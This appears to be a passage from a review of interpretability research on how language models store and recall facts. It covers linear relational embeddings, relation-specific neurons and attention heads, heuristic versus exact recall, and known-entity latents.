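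A third fault is that the model may represent the wrong subject. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens's top token for him is "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gives "machining", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled manufacturing. In such cases the last tokens of the name seem to outweigh the first.

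These problems are most visible for single facts. Within a relation, the lens's and the LRE's rankings of an answer were only weakly correlated, with a median of 0.24. Correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.66 and were lowest for the university and occupation relations. The lens is therefore much better at predicting which relations are linear than which facts are.

### What a theory of storage predicts

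Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason to expect linear readout. In their construction, the subject's vector has a separate block for each relation, so a linear map can extract any attribute. The vector needs about *R* × log *N* dimensions for *R* relations and *N* subjects, so it grows slowly as subjects are added.

One experiment used small transformers trained on random facts. Each relation matched 4,096 subjects with 4,096 different answers, so every answer belonged to one subject, as is nearly true of fathers. When the vectors were large enough, a linear map fitted for each relation recovered the right answer almost perfectly, even for subjects left out of the fitting. In principle, then, a linear map can read out a relation that has many possible answers and only one subject for each.

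When the vectors were too small, the attributes interfered with each other. With 16 relations and 48 dimensions, the model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. It is unknown whether large language models represent some relations poorly because their vectors are too small, but the result suggests one way a relation could become hard to read out.

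In five pretrained models, the researchers also trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject's vector. They used a few hundred to about 1,700 subjects per category. For facts about people, the probes ranked the right token first for 58% to 66% of unseen subjects, depending on the model, compared with 33% to 46% for films. The probes usually did best in the second half of the network, though they already had some success on the initial token vectors. The researchers did not test the parent relation, so the results don't show whether linear probes work for the most difficult relations.

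### Layer and wording

How linear a relation appears depends on the layer from which researchers take *s*. For the sport an athlete plays, the LRE in GPT-J worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the vector stops encoding the athlete and starts encoding a prediction of the next word. In the prompt's earlier examples, "plays the sport of" followed each name, so the model could predict "plays" from the name. When the researchers removed these words, so that each name came directly before its sport, faithfulness no longer dropped in the later layers.

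Changing the wording had little effect on faithfulness for the four relations tested. For capitals, faithfulness was between 84% and 87% in four templates, including one phrased as a question. For occupations, it was between 41% and 46%.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) finds more variation. According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, linearity changes with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. Valer and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, whereas faithfulness considers only the top answer. Both findings could be right, because a change in wording could alter many probabilities and leave the top answer the same. The difference may also arise because Hernandez and colleagues tested only four relations in one model.

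### A different mechanism or a poor approximation?

A low score does not by itself show that the model uses a different mechanism. An LRE is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, estimated near eight subjects, so it can fail because the function curves too much between them. For the 22 countries, the model named every capital correctly, but the map got only 12. For Kazakhstan the map returned the country's name, but that error alone is not a good reason to think the model recalls Kazakhstan's capital by a separate process.

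Partial success also suggests that relations don't divide sharply into those a linear map can read out and those it can't. In GPT-J, faithfulness was 7% for fathers and 6% for chief executives, but editing the subject's vector with the inverted map changed the answer as intended in 28% and 31% of cases, respectively. The map therefore captures something that affects the answer, even when it can't produce the answer on its own.

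On the other hand, two models can recall the same facts but store them differently. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a second set of small transformers whose subject vectors stayed at their random starting values. Given enough dimensions, these models also learned every fact, but a linear map could recover nothing from their subject vectors because the facts were in the weights of later components. In this controlled setting, a failed linear readout did mean that the facts were stored differently.

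The best candidates for a real difference in large models are the relations linking people to their parents and companies to their chief executives. For both relations, the linear map's faithfulness was close to zero in GPT-J and OLMo, and the GPT-J test covered only facts that the model knew. For chief executives, Hernandez and colleagues also tried every layer and several other linear methods without success. These results rule out only a linear shortcut from the subject's vector at one layer to the answer. The model could still enrich the subject and then extract the attribute, as usual, with later layers doing more processing for names that are rarely the answer to other questions.

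## Do different relations use different heads and neurons?

Researchers identify the neurons or attention heads that matter most for each relation and compare them across relations, because a linear map that works for capitals and fails for fathers doesn't show which parts of the model handle either one.

### Neurons that respond to one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They studied Llama 2 7B and 13B on the 12 relations in the LRE dataset with more than 300 facts. These include companies' chief executives, people's parents and stars' constellations. A typical prompt is "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They held back 50 facts per relation for testing and used the rest to search for neurons, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

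Each MLP layer in Llama 2 has three weight matrices, and Liu and colleagues count every number in their outputs as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in the 7B model. For each prompt, they average a neuron's output over all the tokens. They then rank the relation's prompts together with four times as many prompts about other relations, from the highest average to the lowest, and calculate the neuron's average precision. If a relation had only two prompts and they ranked first and third, the score would be the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. A neuron unrelated to the relation would score about 0.2, because one prompt in five is about that relation. The 3,000 neurons with the highest scores, 0.36% of the total in the 7B model, count as specific to the relation.

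Most of these neurons are in the middle layers. Neurons that respond to a particular subject seem to come earlier. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found them mainly in the early layers of the seven models they searched.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the relation-specific neurons matter by setting the neurons' outputs to zero. Accuracy on the held-back facts fell notably for most relations in both models, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-back facts had different subjects from the facts used to find the neurons, so the researchers attribute the fall to the relation itself. But each relation had only one or two English templates, and the held-back prompts used the same ones, so the test cannot distinguish a neuron that represents the relation from one that responds to words such as "headquarters of".

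A test with translated prompts makes the wording explanation less likely. Liu and colleagues translated the held-back prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and switched off the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy fell for most relations in nearly all the languages. In the 13B model, however, switching off the neurons for the relation between a landmark and its country destroyed the model's ability to recall that relation in English but not in German.

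Some neurons may also respond to the type of subject, because prompts about chief executives always name a company and most comparison prompts don't. Liu and colleagues checked this by searching for neurons specific to 11 types of subject, such as companies and landmarks. Several relations shared neurons with their own subject type, but most neurons were specific to either a relation or a subject type, not both.

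### What happens when researchers switch them off

Switching off more neurons makes the model fail on more facts, but the number needed varies widely between relations. In the 7B model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off. Liu and colleagues suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

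The neurons also seem to back each other up. The researchers found 103 prompts that the 7B model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off. With only the additional 2,000 off, it failed on just 25 of these prompts. It answered the other 78 correctly with either group off but not with both off, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example where either of two parts is enough.

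Facts that the models still recalled after losing 3,000 neurons were generally more common in Dolma, a public collection of text that the researchers used in place of Llama 2's undisclosed training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

Many relations share neurons. In the 7B model, the sets of 3,000 neurons for people's occupations and athletes' positions share 297, although the two relations have almost no subjects in common. Two random sets of that size would share about 11. The sets for mothers and fathers share 2,053, but their prompts also name many of the same people.

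When relations share neurons, switching off one relation's neurons can also harm recall of another. In both models, switching off the neurons for athletes' sports strongly reduced accuracy on athletes' positions, but the reverse was not true. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can work out the position. Some less similar relations also affected each other. For example, switching off the constellation neurons reduced accuracy on landmarks' continents, perhaps because both relations involve location.

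Switching off one relation's neurons can also improve accuracy on another. In the 7B model, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when they switched off the neurons of any one of five other relations. They call this interference. Each relation has only 50 test facts, so one extra correct answer raises accuracy by two percentage points, and some of the smaller gains may be noise.

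The relations that affect each other also differ between the two models. Removing the neurons for landmarks' countries improved accuracy on continents in the 7B model but reduced it in the 13B model. Relations about location share many more neurons in the 13B model. The neurons used for a relation therefore seem to depend partly on a model's size and starting weights, even when the training data is the same.

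A neuron can affect the recall of a fact without storing it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested an established method for linking individual MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons, to particular facts. On 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris" and "Jupiter", eight neurons in one layer each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 prompts. Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons control the flow of information from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues similarly hypothesise that relation-specific neurons detect the relation and guide the model towards a suitable answer.

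### Reading the relation from attention heads

Popovič and Färber, in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether a simple classifier could identify the relation from what attention heads add to the residual stream. They used four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B.

The model receives a sentence with the subject and object blanked out and must write it in full. Just before it writes the second missing name, the researchers record the output of every head. They use Liu and colleagues' scoring method to select the 3,000 numbers in these outputs that best identify each relation. They then train a linear probe on five examples from each of five relations.

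On new sentences, the probe identified the right relation in 89.7% to 91.1% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes that used the attention output without separating the heads reached 75% to 87%. When the probe used only the information each head took from the last token of the first name, accuracy was about 65%, which means much of the information about the relation comes from other words. Separating the heads helps only when there are enough examples. With one example per relation, probes that separated the heads scored 38% to 43%, while those using the combined attention output scored 59% to 66%.

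The task was much harder with 16 relations. The table shows scores for eight of them. F1 combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a relation with the share of that relation's sentences it finds. The middle columns, taken from the public database Wikidata, show how many different objects each relation has and how many direct relations link a typical subject and object.

| Relation | Different objects | Direct links per pair | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen3 4B |
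|---|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |
| voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 91% | 83% |
| crosses (bridges and rivers, for example) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 90% | 82% |
| sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76% | 75% |
| follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 70% | 67% |
| mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 47% | 44% |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 41% | 38% |
| part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 40% | 27% |

Popovič and Färber found that the probe was less precise for relations with more possible objects and for pairs with more links between them. The number of objects can't fully explain this, since "follows" has the most and still scores well above "mother". The links may matter because several relations between the same two people could have overlapping representations in the model. The probe may also simply confuse related options. If Virginia King is Demi Moore's mother, then Demi Moore is her child, and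 the test includes "mother", "child" and "spouse" as separate options.

Precision was also higher when the probe relied on fewer heads. The researchers ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the probe's decision and counted how many were needed to reach 95% of the total. They stress that this count describes the trained probe, not the model. A probe might need only a few heads to distinguish constellations from 15 other relations, even if the model uses many more to name the right constellation.

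Even a perfect probe would not show that each relation has its own heads, because the same heads could add a different vector for each relation. The evidence is also correlational. The probe did better on relations whose sentences resemble each other more closely. However, only 5% to 8% of its errors fitted the explanation that it relied on typical words.

### How heads and MLP layers change roles during training

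If relations had dedicated components, we might expect these to emerge during training and keep their function. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked how components' roles changed in OLMo-7B, using 40 snapshots from the first part of training and the finished model. Their dataset has 160 facts across ten relations. Three relations have a person's name as the answer (authors, chief executives and film directors). They call the other seven location-based, although these include athletes' sports and official languages.

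For each token in a sentence, the researchers trace back from the model's prediction and keep only the connections that contribute more than a set amount. They then assign each head the broadest role that fits:

- A general head is active for more than 10% of all tokens, averaged over the facts.
- An entity head passes the 10% mark only for the tokens of subjects and answers.
- A relation-answer head passes it for the answers of a particular relation.
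- A fact-answer head passes it only for the answer to an individual fact.

The table shows how many of the 1,024 heads had each role, and how likely a head was to keep its role from one snapshot to the next.

| Role | Heads in first snapshot | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
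| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

OLMo therefore starts with mostly general heads and adds more specialised ones later. The specialised heads are less stable. A fact-answer head that changed role usually became inactive or turned into a relation-answer head.

The role definitions probably contribute to this instability. Most answers have only a few tokens, so a head that contributes to one token passes the 10% mark for that fact. With 12 to 20 facts per relation, a head can qualify as a relation-answer head by contributing to two or three answers. A head can also have this role for several relations, so the 78 relation-answer heads do not each serve a single relation.

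The MLP layers were more stable. All 32 were active throughout, and the few changes in role were almost all between general and relation-answer. Hakimi and colleagues warn that they used a much higher threshold for MLP layers (90%) and that a whole layer will tend to look general because it contains many neurons. A layer can be active for every relation while different neurons in it matter for different relations, as Liu and colleagues found.

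The location relations and the name relations differed only slightly in how many heads had each role. But in layers 10 to 18, the name relations involved more heads, and those heads changed role more often. OLMo also learned the name relations later, reaching 80% accuracy on them after about 293 billion tokens of training text, compared with about 104 billion for the location relations. Frequency could explain much of this gap, because the subjects and answers in the location relations occur on average 46 times as often in the text that the researchers searched. The dataset includes only facts that the finished model answers confidently, so it can't show whether the two groups still differ for facts that it answers less confidently.

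### Overlapping sets or separate mechanisms?

These studies fit partly shared components better than a separate mechanism for each relation. Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they intervened in the model. Removing a relation's neurons mostly affected that relation, but the sets of neurons overlap, and removing one set sometimes impaired other relations too. Two relations can also rely on different heads that do the same job. For example, *Paths Not Taken* used activation patching to find the most important heads for the language of books and for the classification of animals. The two groups of heads differed, but the model may still recall both kinds of fact by the same steps.

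A similar mixture appears outside factual recall. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to favour words that already appeared in the prompt. The study identified the 80 most important heads across all kinds of relation, then repeated the search within narrower groups. On average, the general set shared 40 heads with the set for a family of relations, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 33 with the set for a single type of relation. The study also reports that 75 of the 80 general heads appeared in at least one single-type set, but this is weaker evidence of sharing than the average overlap, because each extra search gives a head another chance to appear.

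Experiments on a model's internal vectors also suggest that different relations share steps. Agarwal averaged the differences between vectors from prompts with the same subject but different relations, and added the result to the model's vectors in the middle layers. This changed the relation as intended in 62% to 77% of cases, compared with at most 1.5% for random vectors. The later layers can therefore respond to a new relation without any change to their weights or to the subject in the prompt.

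Separate mechanisms would be more plausible if the steps happened in a different order or at different positions for different relations. Agarwal's finding that the relation takes control before the subject is based on averages over six pairs of relations, so a single pair could have a different order without it showing in the average.

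## Does a model answer about an obscure subject the way it answers about a famous one?

A language model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. In the second case, it would give the same answer for an invented Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers studying recall have treated several processes as one. The standard account rests on correct completions, which can't show whether the model recalled the fact or inferred it from a cue. The problem is greatest for obscure subjects, since the training text contains little about them.

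### Four scenarios and three tests

Saynova and colleagues distinguish four scenarios. In exact recall, the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it. In heuristic recall, it answers confidently from a surface cue, such as the sound of a name. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type without confidence. Generic language modelling covers text in which the next word isn't a fact.

Their method, PRISM, builds a separate set of prompts for each scenario. The sets differ between models, because models have memorised different facts and learned different cues. Three tests sort the prompts:

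1. **Is the model completing a fact?** The prompt has to give a subject and a relation, and the prediction has to be of the right type. For a birthplace, "Paris" passes and "the" fails.
2. **Is the prediction confident?** The researchers put the subject into every template they have for the relation and record the model's top three predictions each time. A prediction is confident if it is in the top three for at least five templates. If it appears for only one template, they treat it as a guess.
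3. **Could a surface cue explain the prediction?** One filter looks for overlap between the subject and the answer, as when the model says that the invented city Limanaga is the capital of "Lim". Another asks the model in which country or city the name is common, and flags the prompt if the answer matches. The last one replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and flags the prompt if the same answer is still among the top ten.

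The third test also needs an estimate of whether the model has memorised the fact. Saynova and colleagues use the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a proxy, with a threshold of 1,000. The proxy is based on earlier work that found a strong correlation between page views and memorisation.

| Scenario | Subjects | Example for GPT-2 XL | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real, above 1,000 views | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore |
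| Heuristic recall | Invented by a name generator | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan |
| Guesswork | Real, at most 1,000 views | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia (correct: Berlin) |
| Generic language modelling | Subjects of Wikipedia articles | Nara also enjoyed success in | the |

A prompt enters the exact-recall set only if the model's prediction is confident and correct and no filter flags it. The subjects in the heuristic set are invented, so the model can't have memorised anything about them.

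### What changes inside the model

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect to get the share of the lost probability that restoring one state recovers. In GPT-2 XL, the well-known peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token was clear only for exact recall. For guesswork and generic text, late-layer states at the final position mattered most. No position was decisive for heuristic recall, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. Results were essentially the same in Llama 2 7B and 13B.

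They also repeated the attention knockout experiment in GPT-2 XL. The table shows roughly how far the probability of the answer fell.

| Scenario | Subject tokens blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | little or no fall | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues measured a fall of up to 60% for the subject's tokens, which lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that this earlier experiment averaged over both scenarios. In their results, exact recall depends more on the subject, and less on the early transfer of relation information, than the standard account implies.

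When a model guesses, attention layers at the final position seldom rank the eventual answer first. One hypothesis is that late MLP layers at that position raise its probability instead, using information about both the relation and the subject. In heuristic recall, the answer also seems to come from MLP layers at the final position.

The heuristic result is puzzling for prompts where the cue is the name. If "Hirashima Hideyoshi" leads the model to "Japan", cutting off the name should harm the prediction, yet for such prompts the probability fell only slightly. For prompts where the wording alone suggests the answer, the probability rose. Saynova and colleagues don't explain the small effect for names. Information about the name may have reached the prediction through a later word such as "citizenship", a route that knockout doesn't block.

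### How a mixture hides the difference

To test whether averaging could hide these differences, Saynova and colleagues traced a mixed set of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The average still showed a peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that don't show it on their own.

Suppose, for example, that 330 of 1,000 prompts involve exact recall, and that restoring the state at the last subject token recovers 30% of the lost probability in those prompts and 2% in the other 670. The average is about 11%. If every other position recovers 1%, the plot shows one clear peak, and a reader could easily conclude that the model handles all 1,000 prompts the same way.

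The peak was even stronger without the division by the total effect, because exact-recall prompts tend to have more probability to lose and so dominate the average. The experiment shows that a mixture can produce the published pattern, but Saynova and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the earlier results came from a mixture.

Their audit of the CounterFact prompts provides more direct evidence. They applied the cue filters and the page-view threshold to the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Much of the standard account is based on these prompts.

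| Subject's page views | Cue flagged | No cue flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| Total | 510 | 671 | 1,181 |

The remaining 28 prompts are missing from the popularity counts. By this audit, the model may rely on heuristics for 510 prompts and is unlikely to have memorised the facts in 365. These groups overlap and together contain 703 prompts, which leaves 478, about 40% of the set, as plausible cases of exact recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because the confidence test needs several wordings of each fact and the set has only one.

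Of the flagged prompts, 335 depend on wording, 155 on a person's name and 20 on both. For example, the model completes "[X] is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam" in every case examined, and "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". Adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer in 22 prompts, 20 of which the filters had flagged. Eight prompts contain the word "not" but still count as correct recall, such as one stating that Louis Bonaparte's language is not the language of the "French".

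A flag shows only that a cue would have been enough to produce the answer. GPT-2 XL may still recall that a famous Italian called Giuseppe is Italian, and the name filter flagged most of the 205 prompts it could check. So 510 is better read as the number of prompts where recall is in doubt than as the number where it is absent.

### How reliable the categories are

The filters also miss cues. GPT-2 XL made confident predictions for 1,771 prompts about invented subjects in which no filter detected a cue. Some of the cues are easy to guess. For example, the model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy. Saynova and colleagues left these prompts out of the heuristic set, but the exact-recall set could contain similar undetected cues, and only the page-view threshold guards against them.

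The evidence covers seven relations, six of which have places as answers, and nearly all the templates begin with the subject. For GPT-2 XL, the 1,322 exact-recall prompts come from only 191 facts. The final position had a larger effect when the traced prompts had low-probability answers. The paper suggests that either its confidence test needs improvement or models process low-probability answers differently.

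The exact-recall set contains well-known subjects and correct answers, whereas the guesswork set contains little-known subjects and often wrong answers. Comparing the two sets therefore can't show whether the flow of information changes because the subject is obscure, because the answer is wrong or because its probability is low.

### When the model is wrong about someone famous

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two of these factors by looking at wrong answers about famous and obscure subjects. When a model wrongly answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real association, since Obama and Chicago often occur together in text. It has no such association to use when it answers that an unknown woman called Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

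Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered 12,293 factual prompts. A wrong answer counted as an associated error if attention knockout on the subject's tokens changed the model's whole probability distribution by more than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The table shows how often Llama gave each kind of answer for the least and most popular of three groups of subjects, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views.

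| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

About 1 in 100 errors about the least popular subjects were associated, compared with almost 3 in 10 errors about the most popular. But a third of all answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors, so the model doesn't always use what it has learned about a famous subject.

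Inside the model, associated errors resembled correct recall. Disturbing the subject's vectors or the final position's vector had similar effects on both and much weaker effects on unassociated errors. Comparing the effects of blocking attention is partly circular, because the researchers used those effects to sort the errors, but these two interventions provide a separate check. In the upper layers, the final position's vectors also remained more alike across subjects for unassociated errors (an average similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, against 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors). This suggests that they reflected mainly the template, as in guesswork.

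Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mostly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A classifier that read the final position's vector in Llama distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.69 for associated errors. So whether the subject is obscure seems to affect the process more than whether the answer is wrong. However, the researchers applied the knockout test only to errors, so the correct answers may include lucky guesses and heuristic recall of the kind PRISM tries to remove.

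### Does the model register whether it knows a name?

If models process known and unknown subjects differently, part of the vector at the subject's name might indicate whether the model knows the subject. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that models can represent multi-token names they never saw in training, so having a representation of a name isn't enough to show that a model knows the subject.

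Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such an indicator in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The activation of one such direction is called a latent. For each latent, they calculated:

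separation score = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

A latent that is active for 90% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. For latents that respond to unknown subjects, they reversed the subtraction. They chose the latents whose lowest score across the four types of subject was highest, so that each one had to distinguish known from unknown subjects for players as well as songs.

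The latents that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The attention heads that extract attributes also paid less attention to unknown names. Artificially raising the unknown-entity latent at the last token of a known name reduced attention to that name. This would explain why little information flows from an obscure subject to the final position.

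The latents also affected refusals in the chat version of Gemma. Raising the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Raising the known-entity latent made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

But the changes were very large, about twice the length of the vector they altered. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the latents distinguish known from unknown subjects and that strong steering raises the share of questions the model declines to answer, from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity latent to a high value that still occurs on ordinary prompts, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

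Che and Li also swapped the latent's value between matched questions about known and unknown subjects. Giving a known subject the value from an unknown one reproduced 12% of the normal difference in abstention, and the reverse swap removed 7%. With 148 pairs, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The latent tracks familiarity well, but there is little evidence that it affects whether the model answers.

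Another test compares a rare name with a common one for the same thing, such as "BFP4F" and "Battlefield Play4Free". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector at the name's last token from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent recovered none. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from information at the last subject token, as the standard account would predict, but this latent alone doesn't explain it.

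*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap between detecting an unknown subject and acting on it. In the same small Gemma model, a classifier separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One attention head's output separated obscure real subjects from common ones almost as well, so the signal seems to reflect how familiar a subject is. Part of it may come from the tokens, because the length of a name's initial vector identified invented names with 83% accuracy. When the researchers moved the model's vectors along the average difference between invented and real names, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

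A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the subject. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in its training data, and events after its training ended. The model got about two thirds of the 153 obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after training ended, and nearly all of the questions in that group mention a year. Kazei attributes the refusals to the years in those questions, not to the model's uncertainty about the facts.

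It depends on the model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well language models recognise named people and projects, reports that refusals are common for little-known names and close to zero for universally known ones. But some of the models tested always produced a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

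## Does it matter whether the subject or the relation comes first?

A prompt whose answer is Paris can put the subject first ("France has the capital city") or the relation first ("The capital of France is"). The order could affect how the model computes the answer or whether it answers correctly, and different studies test these two effects. Studies of how the model computes the answer usually include only prompts that it answers correctly, so they can't show that one order makes it fail. Studies of accuracy count right and wrong answers without looking inside the model.

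### What the subject's vector can depend on

Because a left-to-right model can't look ahead, the vector at "France", in any layer, is a function of different words in the two prompts:

subject first: vector at "France" = *f*(France)

relation first: vector at "France" = *f*(The, capital, of, France)

When the subject comes first, enrichment can't depend on the relation, so the subject's vector has to be useful whether the relation that follows is the capital, the language or the currency. When the relation comes first, attention could bring "capital" to the position of "France", and the MLP layers there could add only "Paris".

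The architecture allows this narrow enrichment, but a model may not learn it. The same weights handle both orders, and narrow enrichment would leave out facts that later text may need. In "The capital of France is Paris, and its currency is the", a vector at "France" that held only "Paris" would not help predict the currency. Rohweder and colleagues, summarising earlier research, describe enrichment as a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name and little on the preceding context. However, much of that research used prompts that begin with the subject, where there is hardly any preceding context.

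Some prompts also indicate the relation before the subject even though their template puts the subject first. The LRE experiments, for example, put completed examples before the query. If those examples are three athletes' names, each followed by a sport, the model has evidence of the relation before it processes the fourth name. We can be sure that enrichment is independent of the relation only if nothing before the subject indicates the relation.

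Earlier words can change what a subject's vector contains. Niwa and colleagues showed this with years, in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". When they stopped the name's tokens from attending to the year in the early and middle layers, the right answer became less likely. They also copied the vector at the last subject token from one year's prompt into another's. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's, and on average changed the scores of the remaining years' answers little. A general shift for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject. But a model might use an earlier relation differently from an earlier year.

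Indirect evidence suggests that putting the relation first doesn't completely narrow the vector at the subject. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked chat models questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?", using four templates that all name the relation before the subject. They inserted a vector for a different relation, such as "the capital of", at the final position. The output matched the inserted relation 86.5% of the time for capitals, and 71.5% to 91.8% of the time across the 11 relations they report. The vector at "Germany" had formed after the word "currency", yet the model could still produce "Berlin" from it.

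Agarwal's wrong-entity control, whose prompts also put the relation first, gave a similar result. The model usually answered "French" to a prompt about the capital of France once the final position held the relation "official language".

Neither experiment shows that enrichment is the same in both orders. The vector might mostly just identify the country, and later layers at the final position might supply "Berlin" or "French". A more direct test, which neither study reports, would move the vector at "France" from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of France is". If the output changed from "French" to "Paris", the vector would contain the requested attribute in particular.

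### How the order affects the route to the final position

Geva and colleagues split their CounterFact queries into those that begin with the subject, such as "Ludwig von Mises's domain of work is the", and those that mention it later, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in". They repeated their attention knockout experiment on each group. Subject information reached the final position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation's tokens hurt predictions more when the relation came first, and the effect was spread across all the layers.

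This seems to be evidence against narrow enrichment. If the vector at "WWE" had gathered only the headquarters, the final position would depend less on the relation, and blocking the relation should do less damage, not more. But the two groups also differ in which part of the prompt contains the first token, and GPT-style models rely heavily on that token. In queries that begin with the relation, blocking it also blocks the first token.

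Geva and colleagues suspect this explains the difference. When they left the first token unblocked, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to less than 5%. They ran this check on all the queries together, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the two orders would remain with the first token unblocked.

Knockout would also miss narrow enrichment if it happened, because the vector at "WWE" may already contain information from "headquarter" and pass it on. The two orders are also not fully separate, since in the WWE example the words "is in" still come after the subject.

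Wang and colleagues used causal tracing instead. They ran it once with noise on the subject, as Meng and colleagues did, and once with noise on the relation, and calculated two effects for each state:

subject effect = P(*o*, subject corrupted, state restored) − P(*o*, subject corrupted)

relation effect = P(*o*, relation corrupted, state restored) − P(*o*, relation corrupted)

The experiment used facts from the LRE dataset, covering 22 relations, and the template "Given [X], the [relation] of this one is", which names the subject first. At the final position, Mistral 7B had three stages. Layers 0 to 3 showed neither effect, layers 4 to 15 showed only the relation effect, and layers 16 to 31 showed both. Llama 2 7B had the same stages, but the relation effect did not appear until layer 9.

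Wang and colleagues then tried two templates that name the relation first, such as "Tell me that the [relation] of [X] is". The relation effect still appeared before the subject effect, but the gap was smaller and the three stages were less distinct. They give no figures for the gap, and the plot caption describes the pattern as obvious, which contradicts the text.

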